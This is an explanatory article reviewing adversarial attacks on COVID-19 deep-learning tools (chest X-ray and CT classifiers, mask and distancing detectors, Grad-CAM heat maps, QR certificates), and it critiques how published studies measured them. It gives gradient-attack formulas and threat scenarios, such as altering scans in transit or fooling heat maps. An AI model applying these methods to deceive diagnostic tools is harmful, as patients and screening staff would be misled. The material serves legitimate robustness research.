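# Adversarial attacks on deep-learning tools for COVID-19 detection: chest imaging, thermal screening, distancing and face-mask recognition

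## The pandemic tools and how an adversarial attack on them works

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers and companies trained deep-learning models to find signs of the disease in chest images, pick out people with a fever, and check that people kept their distance and wore face masks. Deep learning fits a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, to examples until its outputs match the known answers. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input or training data that makes its output wrong. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the change a perturbation, which is often too small for a person to notice.

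A chest-imaging model takes an X-ray or a slice of a CT scan and returns a score for each of several classes, typically normal, other pneumonia and COVID-19. A false negative may put an infectious patient on an ordinary ward, while a false positive sends a healthy person into needless quarantine.

Fever screening starts from an infrared camera, which records heat radiation and converts it into a temperature at each pixel. Software finds the face, reads the skin temperature there and compares it with a threshold. The neural network, where there is one, usually does the face-finding, while the alarm comes from a plain comparison of two numbers, so an attacker can aim at either. A false alarm turns away a healthy traveller and a miss lets a feverish one in. (An infected person without a fever passes even when everything works.)

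Distancing and mask tools use ordinary cameras. In a distancing tool, a detector draws a box around each person, and the tool converts the gaps between boxes into metres and flags pairs who stand too close. If the detector misses a person, the tool can't flag any pair that includes them, and crowding goes unnoticed. If the tool underestimates a distance, it gives warnings about people who were far enough apart. A mask tool finds faces and labels each one masked or unmasked, sometimes with a third label for a badly worn mask. Its errors let an unmasked person in or stop a masked one. One such error does far less harm than a missed diagnosis, but a camera at a busy entrance checks many people.

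### From pixels to scores and back

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is a list of 50,176 numbers. The network multiplies these numbers by its parameters (the weights), adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. It repeats this over many layers until one number per class remains. A final function, the softmax, converts those numbers into positive scores that add up to 1, and the model outputs the class with the highest score.

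A network under attack can give a wrong answer with high confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attacked a network that reads handwritten digits. The network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Training uses a measure of error called the loss, written L(x, y) for an image x with correct label y. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the score for the correct class, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives 2.30. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and instead computes how fast the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter.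 To raise the loss, the attacker brightens pixels where this gradient is positive and darkens those where it is negative.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect of such small changes to the networks' largely linear behaviour. In a single weighted sum over n pixels whose weights have average size m, changing every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the sum reduces it by ε·m·n. With ε and m both at 0.01 and the 50,176 pixels of the X-ray, the reduction is about 5, enough to take a class score in a two-class model from 0.92 to 0.07. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and would typically shift the sum by only about 0.02, so a model can tolerate noise well and still fail under attack.

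Apostolidis and Papakostas (2021), in *A Survey on Adversarial Deep Learning Robustness in Medical Image Analysis*, list other explanations, including too little training data and reliance on fragile features. They add that medical models may be more vulnerable than models trained on everyday photographs because the classes often differ very little (early pneumonia looks much like a normal chest) and developers tend to borrow networks that are larger than the task needs.

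### One step, then many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow's group introduced, turns the gradient into an attack in one line:

x_adv = x + ε·sign(∇x L(x, y))

Here ∇x L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, sign replaces each of its entries with +1 or −1 (or 0 where the entry is 0), and ε sets how much each pixel changes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a study of attacks on image datasets, still uses this formula unchanged.

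A toy model that classifies four-pixel images shows the arithmetic. Each pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The model computes s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ − 1, converts s into a COVID-19 score of 1/(1 + e^−s), and labels the image COVID-19 if the score is above 0.5. Suppose the image comes from an infected patient and the attacker sets ε to 0.05.

| Pixel | Original value | Weight | Gradient of the loss | Sign | Value after FGSM |
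|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 2 | −0.90 | −1 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −1 | 0.45 | +1 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 3 | −1.35 | −1 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.40 | −2 | 0.90 | +1 | 0.45 |

Before the attack, s is 0.2 and the score is 0.55, so the model correctly detects COVID-19. After the attack, s is −0.2 and the score is 0.45, so the model misses the infection. The loss rises from 0.60 to 0.80. Pixel 3 has three times the gradient of pixel 2, but both move by 0.05 because FGSM uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. If the only rule is that no pixel may move by more than ε, moving every pixel by the full ε is the best attack on a model this simple.

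Deep networks are not that simple. Their gradient is accurate only near the point where the attacker computed it, and after a big step it may point somewhere else. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore proposed the basic iterative method (BIM). The attacker takes a small step of size α, recomputes the gradient at the new image, steps again, and after each step pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value:

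x_(k+1) = Clip( x_k + α·sign(∇x L(x_k, y)) )

The clipping also keeps pixels within the range that an image can hold. Kurakin's group moved each pixel by one grey level out of 255 per step, and took 10 steps when ε was 8 and 20 steps when it was 16. Repeated steps would gain nothing on the toy model, since its gradient never changes sign, but they help considerably on a real network. Even at the smallest ε, the one-step attack roughly halved the share of 50,000 photographs that the network classified correctly. It then did little more damage until ε passed 32, by which point it was also starting to ruin the pictures for human viewers. BIM was the stronger attack for every ε below 48 and damaged the images less.

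Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure as BIM. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) starts it from a random point within the permitted range instead of from the original image. "Projection" is the general name for pulling the image back into that range. Researchers don't all distinguish BIM from PGD in the same way, so the step size, number of steps and starting point describe an attack better than its name does. The number of steps alone can change a result. One of the paper's networks, trained to resist attack, classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, but only 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps, with the same ε for all three attacks. A study that tries only FGSM can therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

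The attack described so far is non-targeted, because the attacker only wants the model to be wrong. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to give one chosen wrong answer, t. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both formulas. The targeted one uses the loss for t and changes the plus to a minus, because the attacker wants that loss to fall.

x_adv = x − ε·sign(∇x L(x, t))

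Targeted and non-targeted attacks have the same goal when a classifier has only two classes. With three classes the goals differ, and in medicine the difference can matter a lot. A non-targeted attack succeeds if it changes COVID-19 to "other pneumonia", although the patient still receives care for a lung infection. A targeted attack towards "normal" could lead to the same patient being sent home.

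### How large is the change?

Experiments bound the size of the perturbation, because an attacker could otherwise replace the whole picture. The L∞ bound, which FGSM and BIM use in the form given here, limits the largest change to any single pixel, which is 0.05 in the four-pixel example. The L2 bound limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes across all pixels, which is 0.10 in the same example. On the 224 by 224 X-ray, an L2 bound of 1 allows an attacker to turn one pixel from black to white, or to shift every pixel by 1/224, a little over one grey level in 255. An L∞ bound loose enough to allow that black-to-white change would allow it at every pixel.

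Neither bound measures what a radiologist would notice. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such bounds match real threats imperfectly, but defend them because they are exact. They add that a model that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones, though a model that withstands the small changes may still fail under the realistic ones.

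An ε value can be interpreted only if the pixel scale is known. Some programs store pixels as values from 0 to 1 and others as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Mądry and colleagues used an ε of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale for handwritten digits and an ε of 8 on the 0–255 scale for small colour photographs. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) lists the second value as 8/255, or about 0.03, so the limit for the digits was almost ten times as large.

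Papers also report ε, the limit on how much each pixel can change, on other scales. The best-known FGSM example, in which a network labels a panda a gibbon, uses an ε of 0.007. That equals one grey level of an 8-bit image after the network converts the pixel values, but on a 0-to-1 scale one level would be 0.004. If an X-ray study reports ε = 0.01 without a scale, the change could be two and a half grey levels or a hundredth of one, which would be lost to rounding when the image was saved as an ordinary 8-bit file. Mądry's group point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale can turn every image the same flat grey. No classifier could tell such images apart, so failing on them would not reveal anything about a particular classifier.

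### Who could attack, and where

Access to a tool's input is different from knowledge of its model, and a given entry point usually provides only one of them. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, or works from a substitute model. Some writers add "grey-box" for an attacker who knows the network's design but not its weights.

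The first entry point is the transfer of hospital images. Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, suggest that an intruder could alter images in transit over the internet or a local network. This gives the intruder access to the pixels, but FGSM and PGD also require the model's weights. The intruder might get these from a published model, or might instead use a substitute network similar enough for its adversarial examples to work on the target model too.

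Their experiment, from before the pandemic, shows how much access to a model's weights helps an attacker. They trained two large networks to separate diseased from normal chests and attacked 200 test images. Accuracy on the unaltered images was 0.70 to 0.73. Five gradient attacks that used the weights cut it to 0.01 or below. When they made the perturbations on one network and tested them on the other, accuracy was between 0.43 and 0.59. A program that always answered "normal" would have scored 0.535, because 107 of the 200 images were normal. These black-box attacks therefore left the models about as useful as no model, but the models had not been very good to begin with. The attack software looked for the smallest perturbation that would work on each image instead of keeping to a fixed ε, so the near-zero accuracy does not show how visible the changes were, although the researchers judged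 the gradient attacks hard for people to spot.

Someone who can rewrite files inside a hospital could instead swap the X-ray for another patient's or edit the written report. An adversarial perturbation has an advantage over these methods mainly when a person also looks at the image and would notice a cruder forgery.

A second entry point is an online service that accepts images and returns predictions. The attacker controls the input completely but knows little about the model. If the service returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and measuring how the scores change. At two queries per pixel, a single gradient of a 224 by 224 X-ray would take about 100,000 queries, so some methods change many pixels at random and average the results. If the service returns only the class, the attacker must find the boundary between classes by trial and error.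 Dong and colleagues treat these as separate levels of access and assume a limit on the number of queries in both, as a real service might impose.

The person with a motive to attack one of these tools is often the one who supplies the image. Finlayson and Kohane (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, argue that medicine is unusually vulnerable because so much money depends on a diagnosis. Apostolidis and Papakostas mention false compensation claims and doctors who profit from unnecessary surgery. With COVID-19 tools, a traveller might want to avoid quarantine. It is harder to see who would gain from altering a stranger's scan. Carlini and colleagues raise a similar doubt about attacks on self-driving cars, a popular example in the field, because real attackers may have little financial motive to carry them out.

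A third way to attack these tools is through their training data. An attacker who adds altered or mislabelled images to a collection doesn't need access to the finished model's weights, but has to act before training. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes attacks at the training stage from attacks on a deployed model. It singles out the backdoor, which makes the model err whenever a chosen trigger appears. A backdoor requires control at both stages, because someone has to put the trigger in the training images and later present it to the deployed model.

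The last entry point is the scene in front of a camera, which matters far more for the mask, distancing and fever tools than for the chest scanner. A visitor at a door cannot edit pixels, so whatever they wear or carry has to keep its effect through changes of light, angle and distance. Kurakin and colleagues tested a mild version of this. They printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under ordinary indoor light, cropped the photographs automatically and passed them to the classifier. A large fraction still fooled it, but the researchers had the model's weights and held the camera roughly straight at the page. Chest images are easier to attack in this respect. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks in ophthalmology, notes that medical images are highly standardised, so the perturbation need not survive changes of light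 or position.

White-box results are best read as a worst case. Security testing assumes an attacker who knows the system, because secrets leak, and a model that withstands such an attacker should withstand weaker ones. However, a white-box failure does not show how likely an outsider is to succeed.

### Counting successes

The result of a single attack can be reported as three different numbers. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly before an attack and 45 after it. Its accuracy under attack, the share of all attacked images that it still classifies correctly, is 45%. The attack success rate, as Dong and colleagues define it for non-targeted attacks, leaves out the 10 images that the model already had wrong, because the attack did not cause those errors. The attack made the model misclassify 45 of the other 90, so its success rate is 50%. Another paper might subtract the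 accuracy from 100% and report a success rate of 55%.

Even the 50% assumes that none of the 10 wrong answers became right. If five had, only 40 of the original 90 correct answers would have survived, and the success rate would be 56%, with accuracy under attack still at 45%. Attacks can correct wrong answers in practice. When Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues lowered the contrast of images to fool one of their chest networks and then gave them to the other, the second network's accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.81. So readers cannot always calculate a success rate from the accuracies before and after an attack.

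Studies of universal perturbations, where one perturbation is used on many images, tend to report a fooling rate instead. This is the share of images whose predicted class changes, whether or not the first prediction was right. Studies of targeted attacks usually report the share of images that end up in the chosen class. Images that the model already put in that class can inflate this figure. If the target is COVID-19 and the model already assigns 30 of the 100 images to it, an attack that changes nothing scores 30%, unless the researchers leave those images out. Dong's group avoid most of this problem by giving each image a target other than its true class.

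They also found that the ranking of two models can reverse when ε or the number of steps changes, so they prefer a curve over many values of ε to a single number. Most of the pandemic studies report at most a few points on such a curve.

None of these measures separates false positives from false negatives. Suppose an attack reduces a model's accuracy to 50% on a test set of chest images from 50 infected and 50 healthy people. If the model now labels every image "COVID-19", it misses no infections, but 50 healthy people are sent into quarantine. If it labels every image "normal", all 50 infected patients are cleared. Accuracy is 50% in both cases, so distinguishing them requires counting the errors in each class.

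## The 2020 test of six COVID-19 applications

Rahman, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples*, attacked six applications in one study, while most researchers who attacked pandemic tools chose only one kind. The study appeared in the IEEE Internet of Things Journal that August. The "internet of things" means devices that send their data over a network, which in a pandemic include scanners and cameras at doors. The researchers described their work as one of the first studies of its kind and concluded that deep-learning models without a defence against adversarial perturbations remain vulnerable.

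| Application | What the tool produces | What an attacker could change |
|---|---|---|
| Mask recognition from live video | A label for each face | Who gets stopped at the door |
| QR codes used as immunization certificates | A decision to accept or reject | Whether a certificate passes |
| Grad-CAM explanations | A heat map laid over a medical image | Which region looks important |
| CT scans | A diagnosis | The diagnosis |
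| Social distancing and non-invasive biometrics from live video | Positions of people, body measurements | Which pairs the tool flags, or what it measures |
| Chest X-rays | A diagnosis | The diagnosis |

Fever screening is not listed among the six applications. Rahman and colleagues mention thermal cameras as one of the technologies in use against the pandemic, but the closest item on their list is "non-invasive biometrics". That term could include skin temperature, but it is not evidence that they attacked a thermal camera, so the study should not count as a test of fever screening.

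In one example from the mask application, the model labelled the original image "masked" with 98.7% confidence and the altered version "maskless" with 99.13%. If those were the only two classes, the score for "masked" fell from 0.987 to 0.0087, and the loss for that label rose from 0.01 to 4.74. Sending low-confidence cases to a human guard would not have caught the error, because the model's confidence was slightly higher after the attack. A single image does not show how often the attack succeeds. Someone trying to get in without a mask would also benefit more from the opposite error, in which the model labels a bare face "masked", and that may need a larger perturbation.

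### The attack methods

Rahman's group used FGSM, BIM and PGD along with five other methods: MI-FGSM, L-BFGS, C&W, DeepFool and JSMA. (They also used Foolbox, which is a software library for running attacks and not an attack in itself.)

MI-FGSM is BIM with momentum. At each step the attacker adds the new gradient to a running total of the earlier ones, and moves each pixel according to the sign of the total:

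g_(k+1) = μ·g_k + ∇x L(x_k, y) / ‖∇x L(x_k, y)‖₁

x_(k+1) = Clip( x_k + α·sign(g_(k+1)) )

The division puts the gradients from different steps on the same scale, and μ sets how much of the old total carries over. The running total smooths out sudden changes in the gradient's direction, many of which are specific to one network. The resulting image therefore tends to fool other networks more often than an image made with BIM, which helps an attacker who has only a substitute model.

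With FGSM, BIM, PGD and MI-FGSM, the attacker fixes ε in advance and checks whether the model fails, while with the other four methods the attacker looks for the smallest change that makes it fail.

L-BFGS is the oldest of these and takes its name from a standard optimisation routine. The attacker picks a wrong class t and uses the routine to find the perturbation δ that minimises

c·‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t)

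while every pixel stays within its valid range. The first term penalises large changes, and the second falls as the model comes closer to answering t. The attacker repeats the search with different values of c and keeps the smallest perturbation that works.

C&W, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, replaces the loss with a comparison of the class scores before the softmax. The attacker minimises

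‖δ‖² + c·max( Z_other − Z_t, −κ )

where Z_t is the score of the target class and Z_other is the highest score among the other classes. Once the target leads by κ, the second term stops falling and the search can improve only by shrinking the perturbation. A larger κ makes the model more confident in the wrong answer, but it takes a larger change to get there.

DeepFool treats the network as linear, computes the shortest route to the nearest class boundary and moves the image there. It repeats these steps because the real boundary is curved. The four-pixel model from the previous section is already linear, so one step is enough. It computed s = 0.2 for an infected patient and would miss the infection if s fell below zero. DeepFool changes each pixel in proportion to its weight, by −0.022, +0.011, −0.033 and +0.022, plus a tiny overshoot to cross the boundary. The L2 size of this change is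 0.047, less than half of the 0.10 that FGSM produced with ε = 0.05. Most of the reduction comes from stopping at the boundary, since FGSM with ε just above 0.025 would also have worked, at an L2 size of about 0.05.

JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, alters few pixels. The attacker ranks pixels by how strongly changing each one would raise the target class's score and lower the others, then makes large changes to the highest-ranked pixels. In the four-pixel model, the attack succeeds by darkening only pixel 3, from 0.70 to 0.63. On a chest X-ray, this may leave scattered specks, which a radiologist could notice more easily than a faint change across the whole image.

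All eight methods use gradients to alter the input of a trained model, so they are evidence only about attacks at inference (the stage at which a trained model is in use). *Safeguarding IoT Ecosystems from Adversarial Example Attacks*, a 2025 review, cites Rahman's group for the broader claim that adversarial examples are used to attack medical models from training to inference.

A success rate means different things for the two groups of methods. For FGSM at a stated ε, it measures how often a change of that size is enough to fool the model. C&W and DeepFool, with full access to the weights, often reach nearly 100% because they can keep searching until they find a change that works, so the size of that change is the useful result. If C&W fooled a CT model every time and FGSM fooled a mask model 70% of the time, those two figures would not show which model was weaker.

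### Vaccination certificates

An ordinary QR reader decodes the image with fixed rules rather than a neural network. It finds the three squares in the corners, reads the grid of black and white cells as bits, and repairs damaged bits with an error-correcting code that can restore roughly 7% to 30% of the data, depending on the level the issuer chose. A perturbation of a few grey levels is too small to switch any cell between black and white, so the reader recovers the same data.

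The attack therefore matters only where a neural network does part of the checking, for instance by classifying a picture of the certificate as genuine or fake. Rahman and colleagues chose such a target, a QR certificate system based on deep learning. Scanning a QR code is quite separate from classifying a picture of it, and researchers have built codes that ordinary readers scan correctly but that cause an image classifier to mislabel the picture containing them.

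The certificates that most Europeans carried relied on a digital signature. The issuer computed it from the holder's details with a secret key, and the checking app verified it with the matching public key. Changing one letter of the name would make the check fail, and no pattern of pixels can pass it without a valid signature.

*Forged Green Pass from the Internet*, by the security company Kaspersky, describes forged certificates sold on hacker forums and in Telegram channels, some with QR codes that the official app accepted. The sellers advertised with one in the name of Adolf Hitler. To make a certificate that the app accepts, a forger needs the secret key or access to a system that issues certificates, and neither involves fooling an image classifier. In 2021, examining who could issue certificates would therefore have revealed more about the risk of forgery than an adversarial test.

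### Attacks on the explanation

Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the image regions that contributed most to a network's answer. Developers of COVID-19 models often showed these maps to doctors as a reason to trust the diagnosis, since a bright patch over diseased lung is more reassuring than a score alone.

The method uses the network's last convolutional layer, which outputs a set of small grids called feature maps. Each grid records where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the chosen class score with respect to every cell of a grid, and the average of these gradients becomes the weight of that grid. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero:

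heat map = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Software stretches the resulting map over the original image. With a 7 by 7 grid and a 224 by 224 X-ray, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the map is coarse.

Suppose a network has only two feature maps. The first is 1 over the lower left lung and 0 elsewhere, and the second is 1 over a text label in the corner of the film and 0 elsewhere. With weights of 0.8 and 0.1, the heat map is bright over the lung and nearly dark over the label. If a perturbation swaps the weights, the label becomes bright and the lung nearly dark, although the X-ray looks the same to a person.

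An attack aimed only at the diagnosis usually changes the heat map too, because the map's weights are specific to the predicted class. Computer Vision News (2020) reported on a study that compared heat maps before and after attacks on everyday photographs and medical images. The network's attention moved to less important regions in the photographs, and from the lesion to regions irrelevant to the diagnosis in the medical images. The magazine suggested that this may help explain why attacks on medical images are easier to detect. A radiologist has good reason to distrust a COVID-19 diagnosis if the heat map highlights the patient's shoulder.

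An attacker can remove that warning by including the map in the attack. In one version, the attacker keeps the diagnosis and changes only the explanation, by minimising

‖H(x + δ) − H_chosen‖² + λ·‖Z(x + δ) − Z(x)‖²

within the usual limit on δ. H is the heat map, H_chosen is the map that the attacker wants the doctor to see, Z stands for the class scores, and λ sets how strictly the scores must stay put. A correct diagnosis then comes with a nonsensical explanation, and the doctor may throw it out. In the other version, the attacker replaces the second term with the loss for a wrong class. That can produce a false COVID-19 diagnosis with a convincing bright patch over the lung, which is probably the more dangerous combination. It has less to offer an attacker who wants a false "normal", because a healthy chest has no particular spot where the heat ought to be.

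In both versions, the doctor still has an X-ray that looks unaltered. How much harm a false map does depends on whether the doctor reads the X-ray first or goes straight to the bright patch. An experiment with radiologists could show which doctors do, but attacking the model cannot.

### Comparing tools as different as these

The six demonstrations are good evidence that the weakness is not limited to chest X-rays or to one network design. The attacks need only a gradient, which every network trained in the usual way has. A single altered image is enough to prove that a tool can fail, but finding out which of the six fails most easily is much harder, partly because the tools are so different.

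The six applications have no common measure of a successful attack. A diagnosis is either right or wrong, but a researcher has to decide how far a heat map must move before the attack counts. A distancing tool can miss one person in ten and still flag most of the close pairs.

Using the same ε for all six would not make the attacks equal either. Hospitals measure CT density in Hounsfield units, a scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. A typical setting for viewing lungs spreads 1,500 of these units over the 256 grey levels of an ordinary image file, so an ε of 8 grey levels allows a change of about 47 units, roughly the difference between water and muscle. But in the image from a camera at a building entrance, a passing cloud could cause the same change of 8 grey levels.

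An attack's measured success rate is also less certain when it comes from few images. If an attack fools a model on 9 of 10 images, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. With 90 of 100, it narrows to between 82% and 95%. Two tools with attack success rates of 90% and 60%, each measured on 10 images, could easily be equally vulnerable. Retraining the same network from different starting weights or giving PGD a new random start can also change the result, and repeated runs are needed to measure by how much.

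Live video is harder to attack than a still image. An attacker who runs 20 steps of PGD on every frame of a 30-frame-per-second feed has to compute 600 gradients a second, and needs access to the stream between the camera and the computer. The attack also has to succeed on many frames in a row. Suppose it hides a missing mask in 90% of frames and the tool raises an alarm after a single unmasked frame. If the errors were independent, the person would get through one second of video without an alarm only about 4% of the time. The real figure would be higher because neighbouring frames are very similar, but the 90% rate would still be a poor estimate of the person's chance of getting past the door.

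A comparison is much more informative when only one thing varies. Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, ran one set of attacks against several models on a single collection of skin images. Accuracy under attack ranged from between 0 and 7% at the low end to about 74% at the high end. Because the images and attacks were the same, a gap that large is evidence of differences in the models and how their developers trained them, at least for skin images.

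## Altering one X-ray or CT image at a time

In the simplest white-box experiments, researchers compute a new perturbation for each chest X-ray or CT slice from the model's gradient at that image.

### VGG16 and Inception-v3

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Vulnerability in Deep Transfer Learning Models to Adversarial Fast Gradient Sign Attack*, attacked VGG16 and Inception-v3, two networks that many COVID-19 studies had used. The group reused weights from training on everyday photographs and trained new final layers on chest images. This method, called transfer learning, helps when images are scarce. They set aside 54 of their 268 X-rays and 150 of their 746 CT images for testing. The models only had to classify each image as COVID-19 or not.

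On unaltered X-rays, VGG16 made one mistake and Inception-v3 made none. On CT, each model classified 126 of the 150 images correctly. The group then ran FGSM at eleven values of ε, and the table gives the percentage accuracy for seven of them. The conversion to grey levels assumes that pixel values ran from 0 to 1, which fits the group's observation that people could see the changes at an ε of about 0.08.

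| ε | Grey levels (of 255) | VGG16, X-ray | Inception-v3, X-ray | VGG16, CT | Inception-v3, CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 98.1 | 100 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| 0.0003 | 0.08 | 96.3 | 98.1 | 78.7 | 63.3 |
| 0.0007 | 0.18 | 96.3 | 94.4 | 70.7 | 40.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 68.0 | 31.3 |
| 0.003 | 0.77 | 74.1 | 66.7 | 36.0 | 21.3 |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 29.6 | 57.4 | 18.0 | 21.3 |
| 0.009 | 2.3 | 16.7 | 55.6 | 3.3 | 21.3 |
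| 0.01 | 2.6 | 7.4 | 55.6 | 1.3 | 21.3 |

The CT figures in the paper's abstract are misleading because they come from attacks of different sizes. The 36% for VGG16 was measured at an ε of 0.003, and the 40% for Inception-v3 at 0.0007. Together they make the networks look about equally weak on CT, although Inception-v3 did much worse than VGG16 at both sizes. The abstract's X-ray figures, 16.67% for VGG16 and 55.56% for Inception-v3, both match the table at an ε of 0.009.

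It would also be a mistake to read the abstract's 0.009 for X-rays and 0.003 for CT as the points where errors begin. The group offered them as examples of changes too faint to see. Errors begin far earlier: at 0.0001, the smallest ε they tried, Inception-v3 already got six more CT images wrong than before. And where the abstract has the score for the correct class dropping "to 0.24", the paper's own averages show a drop *of* 0.24, from 0.997 to 0.754, for X-rays that VGG16 still classified correctly. (A model with two classes cannot classify an image correctly with a score of 0.24.)

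A later paper on defences, *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, lists the accuracy drop in this experiment as "up to 7.41%". That figure was VGG16's remaining accuracy at an ε of 0.01, after a drop of about 91 percentage points. The mistake makes one of the most damaging attacks in that paper's comparison look like the mildest.

Saving an image as an 8-bit file rounds away any change smaller than half a grey level, or about 0.002 on a 0-to-1 scale. Every result for an ε below that, including the 40% for Inception-v3 on CT, therefore requires an attacker who can pass unrounded numbers directly to the model. At an ε of 0.003, the change rounds up to one grey level, so it would survive in a file that an intruder planted on a hospital network.

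Inception-v3's accuracy stops changing as ε grows. On CT it falls to 32 correct images at 0.003 and stays there for all four larger values. On X-rays it stays at 30 from 0.007 upwards. Pal, Gupta and colleagues took this network to be comparatively robust, but FGSM may never have changed the images that the network still classified correctly. Before the attack, Inception-v3's average score for the correct class on these X-rays was 1 to six decimal places. When a score is that close to 1, the computer can round the loss and its gradient to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM then leaves the image unchanged at any ε.

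The scores after the attack fit that explanation. Among X-rays that Inception-v3 still classified correctly, the average score fell by 0.020 at an ε of both 0.002 and 0.008. VGG16's drop doubled over that range, from 0.12 to 0.24. An attack on the class scores before the softmax, such as C&W, would not stall in this way and could be used to test whether the robustness is real.

### A perturbation that grows until the label flips

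Li and Liu (2023), in *The Threat of Adversarial Attack on a COVID-19 CT Image-Based Deep Learning*, reported a more dramatic result, with accuracy on uninfected scans falling from 80% to 0%. They used the same 746 CT images, which another team had extracted from COVID-19 preprints, and adapted ResNet-50 by transfer learning. The classifier was fairly weak even before the attack, with an average accuracy of 76.27%. The test set held 35 infected and 40 uninfected scans. They attacked only the uninfected ones.

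Their algorithm computes the gradient once, at the original image, and keeps its sign. It adds one small step of size α in that direction and checks the model's answer. If the label has not changed, it goes back to the original image and adds two steps, then three, and so on:

x_k = Clip( x + k·α·sign(∇x L(x, y)) ),  k = 1, 2, 3, …

The loop ends when the label changes or k reaches a limit. The published listing leaves out the line that classifies the image again in each round, but the loop cannot work without it. The method is plain FGSM with an ε that keeps growing, unlike BIM, which recomputes the gradient after every step. On the earlier four-pixel model, with α at 0.01, the sum s starts at 0.2 and drops by 0.08 a round. The label flips in the third round, when s reaches −0.04 and each pixel has changed by 0.03.

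As with C&W and DeepFool, the search can continue until the model mislabels almost any image, so an accuracy of 0% may depend more on the limit on k than on the model. The useful result is k·α, the size of the change when each label flipped.

Li and Liu published their model's accuracy at each perturbation size. Without an attack, it classified 32 of the 40 uninfected scans correctly. That number did not fall at an ε of 0.1, a change they said people could not notice. At 0.3, when they said people could notice the change, the model still got 30 right. It got 22 right at 0.4, 14 at 0.6 and 3 at 0.8, and reached zero only at 0.9.

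They do not give the pixel scale. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.9 would be more than enough to turn every scan the same flat grey, which takes only 0.5. The usual preparation for ResNet-50 divides each pixel by a standard deviation of a little under a quarter of the full range. If they added the perturbation after that step, 0.1 would be about 6 grey levels and 0.9 about 52. Even then, their model lost no accuracy at 6 grey levels, while VGG16 classified only 2 of 150 images from the same collection correctly at 2.6 levels. The differences between the networks and their training seem unlikely to explain such a large gap on their own.

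The experiment also covers only false positives. Li and Liu had insurance fraud in mind, where someone alters a healthy person's scan to claim money for an infection. Their figures don't measure the opposite error, in which the model clears an infected patient.

### Which network is weakest?

*Evaluation of the impact of physical adversarial attacks on deep learning models* (de Aguiar, Marcomini and colleagues, 2022), a medical imaging conference paper, compared five networks on chest X-rays: DenseNet201, ResNet-50V2, MobileNetV2, NasNet and VGG16. Despite the word "physical" in its title, it used ordinary FGSM on image files. Without an attack, the networks' precision was around 99%, meaning that nearly all their COVID-19 labels were right. MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, had the largest drop, from 98.61% to 67.73%. VGG16 had the smallest, although it had done far worse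 than Inception-v3 in the 2021 X-ray experiment.

The two rankings are compatible because VGG16 is the only network in both, and it could be weaker than Inception-v3 and stronger than the other four. But that doesn't explain why VGG16 lost over 80 points in one experiment and less than 31 in the other.

The size of the attack could explain the disagreement. In the 2021 results, VGG16 was clearly the weaker network only at an ε of 0.005 or more. At 0.003, it was ahead of Inception-v3 by 7 points on X-rays and 15 on CT. VGG16 would therefore have looked more robust in a test at 0.003 alone, with a loss of 24 points on X-rays. If de Aguiar and colleagues used an attack that mild, their result agrees with the earlier one.

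Differences in training and image preparation could matter as much. Inception-v3's suspiciously flat accuracy may have made VGG16 look worse by comparison than it was. The standard image preparation in Keras, a popular software library that offers all these networks, leaves VGG16's inputs on a scale about 255 units wide but puts MobileNetV2's between −1 and 1. If a researcher adds the same ε to both after that step, the change to VGG16's image is over 100 times smaller relative to the range, which would make VGG16 look robust in any comparison. It is unknown whether this happened in the 2022 experiment, but anyone repeating it should state ε in grey levels.

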